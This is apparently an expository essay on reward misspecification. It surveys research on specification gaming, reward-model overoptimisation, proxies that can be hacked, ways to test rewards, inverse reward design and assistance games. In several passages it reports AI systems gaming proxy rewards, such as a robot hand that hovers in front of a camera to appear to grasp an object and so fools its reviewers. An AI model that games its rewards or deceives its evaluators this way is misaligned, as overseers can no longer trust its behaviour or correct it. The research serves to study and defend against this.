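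Researchers use the term *proxy* for a crude reward that stands in for the true one. By 2020, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, in *Specification gaming*, had collected around 60 cases of programs that scored well on a proxy without doing the task. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down.

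Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how the problem changes as the programs improve, which such anecdotes don't show. They used nine proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They mostly varied the size of the network, and checked some of the results by varying the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the program became more capable, and in four of these cases the fall was sudden.

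In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal included a short average commute, which the proxy replaced with a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never completed its commute. Someone who had watched only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this behaviour.

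The other four proxies caused no such loss. In the Atari game, for instance, a reward for surviving without shooting also raised the game score, because better pilots lived longer and passed more checkpoints. Pan and colleagues designed the proxies themselves, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often crude rewards fail in practice.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of a human to supply the "gold" scores. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. They then examined the gold scores of the chosen answers.

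They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original one. This divergence measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved. The gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. It rises, peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting level at d = α/β. That is twice the distance to the peak, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train no separate reward model.

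Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Then on average half of any improvement in the proxy score is real, so picking an answer with a higher proxy score still raises the true score on average. If the true score falls instead, the proxy's errors must be worse among extreme answers than among ordinary ones.

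Unlike Pan and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that larger language models didn't over-optimise more than smaller ones. The difference may arise because Gao and colleagues compared models at equal distances from their starting points, while a more capable program can also move further from its starting point.

More data allows more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. In a simplified model, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the largest possible gain is roughly

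σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln M)

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted divergence and M is the number of relevant comparisons. Increasing M from a thousand to a million doubles ln M from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the possible gain by only about 40%. Allowing a divergence much above ln M gains nothing and risks over-optimising. The formula closely fitted the results of their experiments, which had up to 300,000 comparisons but again used a reward model in place of people.

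Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent capable enough to find the best policy for any fixed reward on outcomes. They call the result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set no higher than what an untrained, ignorant policy would achieve. To stay above the threshold, the reward has to contain a minimum amount of information about what people want:

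bits needed ≥ D / p

where p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about even the most attainable outcome, averaged over possible environments. D measures how far the threshold lies above what an agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary reward.

The conclusion depends heavily on these two numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, a result of 0.01 from arbitrary rewards and p equal to one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot to collect but possible. Marklund and colleagues consider far more extreme cases, where acceptable outcomes are so rare that identifying one could take terabytes, but they don't estimate the numbers from data. The proof also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about others, or nothing about those outside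 a known group of similar outcomes. Real preferences probably generalise better than that.

They also prove that a limited optimiser can do better than the ignorant policy, even with very little information about what people want.

### Proxies that work only under ordinary behaviour

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward, and proves that this condition is nearly impossible to meet. If the machine may choose any policy, including random mixtures, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score.

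A planner that counts only junctions ranks B above A and A above the main road, which is correct. But suppose it can also take B on 80% of mornings and the main road on the other 20%. This mixture averages 2.6 junctions, so the planner ranks it above A, although its true value is −17 and A's is −16. The planner would still choose B as the best route, so a proxy can be hackable without making her route any worse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected proof that useful unhackable proxies exist when the list of policies is finite, under a mild condition.

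Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a looser standard. They require only that the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations reached by some *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

Suppose the cyclist's base policy is to take A, B and the 30-minute detour equally often. Over these three routes, the correlation between the minutes-only reward and her true reward is 0.40. Adding the main road changes it to −0.75. The planner picks the main road, which has a true reward of −25, while her base policy averages −16.

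Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement. Measure all improvements over the base policy in standard deviations, and let c be the correlation. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/c) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − c²) χ²)]

where χ² measures how much more often the new policy visits each situation than the base policy did. With c = 0.9, suppose a policy keeps to the half of the base policy's situations that the proxy rates highest. If the proxy scores follow a bell curve, its proxy improvement is 0.8 and χ² is 1, so it is sure to gain at least 0.4. A policy that keeps to the top 1% has a proxy improvement of 2.7, but χ² is 99, and the bound allows a true *loss* of 1.9. The bound doesn't apply at all to a policy that does something the base policy never does, such as taking the main road.

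The formula suggests subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar situations from the proxy reward. Developers of language models already penalise unfamiliar *actions*, but small changes in action can add up. In the glucose simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward (higher is better) for both kinds of penalty.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) |
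|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on unfamiliar actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on unfamiliar situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty on situations prevented the disasters, and in two of the simulations it worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. However, each result uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. The strength recommended in theory depends on the correlation, which is also unknown. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same framework to look for policies that still perform well under the worst true reward the correlation allows.

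*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) states more generally that if we know how large the proxy's error can be at each distance from a baseline policy, limiting the distance also limits how much the proxy can overestimate. The paper treats finding those limits for a real evaluator as a separate problem, and it is probably the harder one.

### Testing a reward without knowing the true one

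The easiest test is *held-out prediction*, which means estimating the reward from some of the rides and using it to predict the others. Poor predictions show that something is wrong, but good ones give no information about the main road. Accuracy can also be a misleading summary. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, training with the less accurate reward model can raise the true reward much faster. This can happen if the more accurate model gives nearly equal scores to everything the machine initially produces, so the machine has little to learn from.

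A programmer should also not use the proxy to evaluate results that were selected with it. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the best of 99 answers beats an ordinary answer 99% of the time when both are scored by the proxy used to choose it. Yet the chosen answer's regret can grow as the number of answers increases.

*Transfer* tests use new conditions, such as the roadworks, because a wrong reward can produce the right behaviour until something changes. These tests cover only the changes that occur. Villin and colleagues could measure the worst regret over a whole set of environments only because they had simulated the expert.

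Another approach is to measure the distance between two reward functions directly, without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, first converts each reward into a standard form that removes potential shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two over a chosen set of moves:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Shaping doesn't affect comparisons between the cyclist's routes, so we can apply the formula to whole routes. Over A, B and the detour, the minutes-only reward is 0.55 from the true reward, and adding the main road increases the distance to 0.94. Over all four routes, the junctions-only reward is 0.15 from the true reward.

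Gleave and colleagues compared several learned rewards with the true one in their maze, then trained new policies on each reward. They also used an unseen maze with its wall in a different place.

| Reward | Distance, expert's data | Distance, mixed data | True score, same maze | True score, unseen maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
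| Learned from comparisons | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, reward on states | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, reward on states and actions | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Small distances predicted good scores, even in the unseen maze, for every reward except Mirage, whose flaw showed up only with the mixture of expert and random movement. The policies trained alongside the two adversarial rewards scored about −5 in the original maze, so testing those policies would not have revealed that both rewards were useless for training new policies.

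EPIC also provides a bound on regret, but the bound is very loose. It includes a factor that depends on how well the chosen moves cover those the policies make. In a town with 50 forks and two exits at each, this factor can be as high as 5,000 when all moves are chosen equally often. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on impossible moves, where they are inaccurate because no training data covers them. The paper proposes another distance, DARD, which takes the transition probabilities into account.

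Skalse and colleagues define STARC, a family of distances that also ignore differences between rewards that average out over the possible next states. They prove that, for a given environment, a small STARC distance guarantees low regret, and a large one means that some change of policy would cause high regret without lowering the crude reward. On 49,152 pairs of random rewards, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and up to 0.87 for the STARC distances they highlight. But a STARC distance applies to only one set of transition probabilities, so the programmer would have to recompute it for the roadworks. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, though the estimates still ranked the rewards correctly.

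Outside simulations, nobody has the true reward to compare with, whichever of these distances is used. One can build a careful stand-in once, at some expense. If the stand-in is within 0.10 of the truth on EPIC and a new reward is within 0.05 of the stand-in, the new reward is within 0.15 of the truth, but someone has to justify the 0.10. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing rewards from different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. I would give this little weight when the methods share data or assumptions, because an unrecorded junction then causes the same error in all of them.

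*Human review* avoids this problem if the reviewers can tell a good result from a bad one. The cyclist would reject the main road as soon as she saw it on a map. But some faults may be hidden from reviewers. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to be grasping the object. Reviewers who approve a weak program's behaviour also learn little about what a stronger one will do with the same reward, given the sudden changes that Pan and colleagues observed.

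| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction | Rides not used for estimation | Anything outside the usual rides |
| Transfer | Behaviour under changed conditions | Changes nobody tried |
| EPIC | A trusted reward and broad coverage of moves | Errors in places the coverage leaves out |
| STARC | A trusted reward and samples of the transitions | Changes in the transitions |
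| Human review | The policy that will actually be used | Hidden faults and rare situations |

These tests fail in different ways, so combining them makes sense. For a route planner, I would start by having people review the routes on which the candidate rewards differ most, since this takes a few minutes and would have caught the problem with the main road.

### When a crude reward is good enough

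Like a stated objective, a crude reward is good enough if the person would accept the largest regret it could plausibly cause. The programmer can work this out without knowing the true reward, using a range that contains it, such as the cyclist's 3 to 6 minutes per junction, and a list of what the planner could do. If the planner counts only minutes and can choose only between A and B, the cyclist loses at most 6 minutes. If the main road is also on the list, she could lose 36 minutes, and she would lose at least 12 wherever her true reward falls in the range.

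Restricting the options can help as much as improving the reward. Suppose the planner still ignores junctions but may offer only routes with 1 to 3 of them. The overestimates then differ by at most 2 junctions, so she can't lose more than 12 minutes, however many such routes the town builds. If the planner also counts each junction as 5 minutes, when it really takes 4, the limit falls to 2 minutes. A similar calculation would have exposed the driving rewards under which a crash scored higher than staying parked.

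The same crude reward needs another check whenever the planner gets a larger map, a better search method or more control over the world. A planner that only picks among known streets can go wrong in only a few ways. If the town used the minutes-only reward to redesign its roads, nobody could list the possible designs in advance, and the chosen design could replace every quiet street with a fast one full of junctions.

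## Acting on an uncertain reward and asking for more

Suppose the planner has narrowed the value of avoiding a junction to either 1 minute or 8 minutes, with equal probability. It can keep both values and compare the routes' expected costs in minutes, rather than choosing one value.

| Choice | Cost if a junction is worth 1 | Cost if a junction is worth 8 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 23 | 44 | 33.5 |
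| Route B | 27 | 34 | 30.5 |
| Ask first, then choose | 23 (A) | 34 (B) | 28.5 |

If the planner can't ask, it should choose B. Asking first saves an expected 2 minutes, which is the value of the answer. A question that takes her half a minute therefore saves more time than it takes on the first ride, and the planner can use the same answer every morning.

An answer has value only if it could change the route. If the two possibilities were 4 and 8 minutes, B would be better in both cases and asking would gain nothing on an ordinary morning. Unreliable answers are also worth less. If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking saves 1.3 minutes instead of 2. If she is wrong more than about 29% of the time, the planner should choose B whatever she says.

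### Planning for the average and for the worst case

When the planner can learn nothing more before it acts, choosing the lowest expected cost is the same as planning with the average reward, which minimises expected regret.

Averaging also requires a common scale. The table measures everything in minutes. Suppose the planner instead fixes the cost of a junction at 1, so that a minute costs either 1 or 1/8. The average cost of a minute is then 0.5625, which makes the total 14.25 for A and 15.63 for B, and the planner chooses A. The two possibilities are the same as before, but the table treats a cyclist who would ride 8 minutes to avoid a junction as hating junctions more, while the new calculation treats her as minding riding less. Her rides don't reveal the scale of her weights, so the programmer has to choose one.

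A more cautious planner chooses the route with the lowest worst-case cost. When roadworks add 5 minutes to B, its cost is 32 or 39, with an average of 35.5. A planner that minimises the average cost now chooses A, at 33.5, but A's cost could be as high as 44, so the cautious planner chooses B. It accepts 2 extra minutes on average to avoid the worst outcome, which is not worthwhile for a commute but could be sensible if the worst outcome were a crash.

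The worst case depends on the reference point the planner compares each route with. If the reference is B, the planner stays with B because A could be up to 5 minutes worse, and if it is A, the planner stays with A because B could be up to 9 minutes worse. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe this problem in *Inverse Reward Design* and test several reference points. The behaviour the machine had shown in training worked best in their tests, though they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

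### A written reward as evidence

"Inverse Reward Design" is mainly about how a machine should use a reward function that someone has written for it. Designers make mistakes, but they usually have some settings in mind and check that the machine behaves well there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the true one only in those settings.

Write w̃ for the written weights and w for the true ones. Let φ̃ be the feature totals that the machine would collect, on average, by following w̃ in the settings the designer had in mind. The designer is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there:

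P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

where β measures how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Computing it exactly requires solving a planning problem for each one, so the researchers approximate it. In one approximation, the machine computes how it would behave under the written reward, treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

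Suppose the programmer wrote −0.5 per minute and −2 per junction while looking at a map on which every route was lit. Any weight on darkness would have produced the same rides, so its absence from the written reward is no evidence that the cyclist doesn't mind the dark. When the unlit canal path from the earlier example opens, it scores −13 plus an unknown amount for darkness, against −15 for B. If that amount is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and +5, a planner that uses the average scores the canal at −13 and chooses it. One that uses the worst case scores the canal at −18 and keeps her on B, so the uncertainty protects her only if the planner is also cautious.

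The researchers tested this combination with a simulated robot that had to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The map the designer had in mind was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of the test map was lava, which the written reward didn't account for. In the harder versions, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 measurements whose typical values depended on the terrain.

A robot that followed the written reward literally was liable to drive into the lava. A robot using inverse reward design and worst-case planning reliably avoided it when each kind of terrain had its own feature, and did about as well when the designer had fitted the reward directly to the raw measurements. Every method did much worse when a classifier labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Taking the worst case separately at each step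 worked better than taking it over a whole route, because the robot had only a sample of possible rewards and few of them gave a low value to every terrain at once.

No people took part, and the simulated designers' mistakes followed a simple pattern. The method also makes the robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold, and it can't be expected to work if none of the candidate rewards resembles the true one.

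Asking the designer can resolve some of this uncertainty. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who wants a program to book her flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight from a test list, a $7 non-stop one, and never notices that she has left out the penalty for overnight flights. The method offers her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. With one, the program would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't choose either flight from the full list, but her preference between them reveals the missing penalty.

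In simulations with 20 features, a handful of small questions like this led to better choices in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design. The ordinary method learns only which written reward the designer considers best, while a series of comparisons can show how she ranks the others.

### Why a person should teach

So far, the cyclist has ridden as she normally would or answered questions. If she knows that the planner is learning from her, she may do better to ride differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a person and a machine, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both can act, and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a prior over possible rewards and learns from what the person does. If she wants coffee, the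 machine aims for her to have coffee, rather than wanting coffee for itself.

In one example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely at first.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she acts as though the robot weren't there, she makes 2 staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5. It can't learn any more, so it plans for the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. By the same calculation, making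 one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

The expert's best action is therefore not always the best demonstration. The researchers also tested this with simulated people who steered a robot around a grid while it learned the reward by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. An expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while a teacher chose a path that also showed the robot other rewarding places. The table gives the robot's regret when it later acted alone, averaged over 500 reward functions.

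| Demonstration | 3 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 11.3 | 16.1 |
| Teacher | 0.2 | 4.3 |

With 10 features, teaching cut regret by almost three quarters but reduced the squared error in the weights only from 15.3 to 13.3, so the robot learned enough to act well without learning the reward accurately. However, the simulated teachers knew exactly how the robot would interpret them, and real users generally don't.

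### When the machine misreads the person

If the person is teaching the machine, the machine has to expect it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show what can go wrong when it doesn't in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants one of two structures. The first needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top.

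Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief in the first structure, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the first structure has to do this. Someone who wants the second, and ignores the robot, would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief in the first structure rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

This is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the second structure. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which again completes the second structure. Whenever the robot's initial belief in the second structure is above two thirds, the person cannot get the first.

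If the robot expects the person to teach it, it can infer that someone who wanted the second structure would have made this clear by starting on top. A block at the side therefore identifies the first structure immediately, and the person loses nothing by placing it there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough to achieve the best possible result in any game where each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it.

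The benefit depends on the person following the same convention. If people want the first structure 20% of the time, matching the belief in the example, we can calculate how often each pair builds the wrong one.

| Robot | Person ignores the robot | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Expects her to ignore it | 20% | 20% |
| Expects her to teach | 40% | 0% |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers raised this worry, but reply that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result. That is a good argument for users who can learn the convention, but it doesn't help someone who puts down a block without meaning anything by it.

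A wrong prior can be just as harmful. If the robot gives the first structure zero probability, Bayes' rule can never raise that probability, however clearly the person signals.

### From two goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

In general, solving an assistance game means planning for everything the machine might learn later, which quickly becomes impractical, so most researchers studied games with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person sees the plan of the house. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

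A standard reinforcement learning algorithm hardly helped, because most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong early in training and it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

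The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant with, so they compared several models with recordings of five real people.

| Model of the person | Prediction error (cross-entropy, lower is better) | House finished after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal, best version | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

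The near-optimal model built much too fast and predicted people's actions badly. The imitation model predicted them best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Adding planning to imitation gave a realistic speed with almost the same accuracy. An assistant trained with this last model built 26% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to copy a human helper built only 3%.

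Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other blocks at that height.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals, but the goals were all houses from the same collection, so the assistant had a suitable prior. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the task is complete. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, but how well the training worked would depend on how closely the simulated user resembled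 real users.

Another line of work drops the assumption that the person and the machine already understand each other's signals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient algorithms that let both learn from repeated interaction. The guarantee on their total reward is relative to a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies would have earned.

### Choosing comparisons and the settings for them

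Many methods ask people to compare two options, and a comparison is most informative when the plausible rewards rank the options differently. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates such comparisons by drawing several different rewards from the current posterior, computing the best behaviour under each, and picking the pair of behaviours whose comparison should reveal most about the weights. It also searches for an imaginary setting that makes the comparison more informative, much as one can choose environments for demonstrations. For the cyclist, it might invent a map with a quiet detour whose length makes it worth taking at 8 minutes per junction but not at 1.

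In one study, 25 people each answered six questions per task and method. The tasks were to carry a cup across a table without passing over electronics and to plan a delivery route that avoided asphalt. The table gives the median correlation between the learned reward and the one participants were asked to convey.

| How the program chose comparisons | Table | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
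| Random movements in random settings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on its current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except the one over random movements in the table task. Participants also found its questions easier to answer. But the researchers had told them what to prefer, so the study doesn't show how well the questions bring out a person's own preferences.

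The program also chooses questions by how much they should reveal about the weights rather than how much they would improve decisions. Learning whether a junction is worth 6 minutes or 8 would narrow the estimate of the cyclist's weights, but she should take B over A either way, even during the roadworks.

### Telling people what the machine is unsure of

A person can give more useful evidence if she knows what is missing. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot detects gaps by looking at how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If someone always carries a mug upright but passes the laptop at very different distances, she was probably paying attention to the tilt and not to the laptop. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have had too much to think about. The robot displays a message saying it is uncertain about the distance to the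 laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

Twelve people guided a real robot arm under three conditions: receiving no guidance, watching the robot carry out what it had learned, and reading an explanation that named the uncertain feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the explanation improved the learned behaviour by 0.021 on average, while the other two conditions made it worse by 0.018 and 0.016.

Most of this difference came from how the algorithm used the demonstrations. After an explanation, it treated the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the named feature and the old ones as evidence about the rest. Without this weighting, the explanation condition also made the behaviour worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used the weighting, they no longer differed significantly. The explanation still matters, because without it the algorithm has no good reason to assume that people were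 concentrating on that feature. But giving an explanation didn't reduce the effort people reported, and only five of the twelve preferred it.

Watching the robot often led participants to the wrong diagnosis, possibly because one movement can have many faults. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) suggest choosing more carefully which behaviour to show people. For example, merging near another car reveals more about a self-driving car's priorities than moving into an empty lane. In their study, people predicted the car's behaviour best when the program choosing the examples allowed for people's imprecise reasoning and covered all the car's driving strategies.

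*Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up by the three researchers behind the robot-arm study, has the robot ask for comparisons instead of more demonstrations. The method keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-covered features, discards what they seemed to show about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The questions then concentrate on the neglected features. In simulations, this improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions, compared with starting from the unedited demonstrations. The largest improvement in any one case was 30.8%.

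In a study with 12 people, the edited starting point and an explanation of what to attend to each helped significantly, and they helped more together. The explanations also made the questions easier. However, the researchers gave the program the correct list of neglected features, and a wrong list would have made it discard good evidence.

Focusing on one feature also leaves out how to balance it against the others. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the results with explanations improved at first and then declined because the answers lacked this information. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature. If the planner tells the cyclist to compare two routes only by their junctions, it will learn that she prefers fewer junctions but not how many extra minutes she would ride to avoid one.

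### Corrections that fit no candidate reward

All these methods choose among rewards that the programmer has thought of. Suppose the planner considers only 1 minute and 8 minutes per junction, but the true value is 4. Over 100 ordinary mornings, the cyclist takes B 73 times. With β = 1 and a penalty of 0.5 per minute, the first candidate predicts 12 trips on B and the second predicts 99. Neither prediction is close to 73, but the record is about ten billion times as probable under the second, so the planner becomes practically certain that a junction is worth 8 minutes. It then keeps recommending B during the roadworks, which leaves her 3 minutes worse off per ride.

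Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other. To notice the problem, the programmer also has to check whether the best candidate predicts her behaviour well. Here it predicts about 1 trip on A, but she made 27.

Estimating β along with the weights doesn't always reveal the mistake. With 8 minutes per junction and β = 0.2, the model predicts exactly 73 trips on B, so she merely looks careless. But it also predicts that she will take B on 62% of mornings during the roadworks, whereas she takes it on 18%. No positive β fits both the 73 trips and the 18%. Overrides under new conditions are therefore especially useful, so the planner should record them instead of dismissing them as noise.

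*Asking Smarter Questions* mentions earlier methods in which a robot checks how well its candidate rewards explain a person's input and flags anything that none of them can explain. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add that a robot would typically lose confidence and not act after seeing something very unlikely under every candidate. A route planner can fall back on the route its user usually takes in those conditions. It should then ask her an open question, such as what was wrong with its suggestion, because a choice between 1 minute and 8 minutes doesn't let her answer 4 or mention that the path is unlit.
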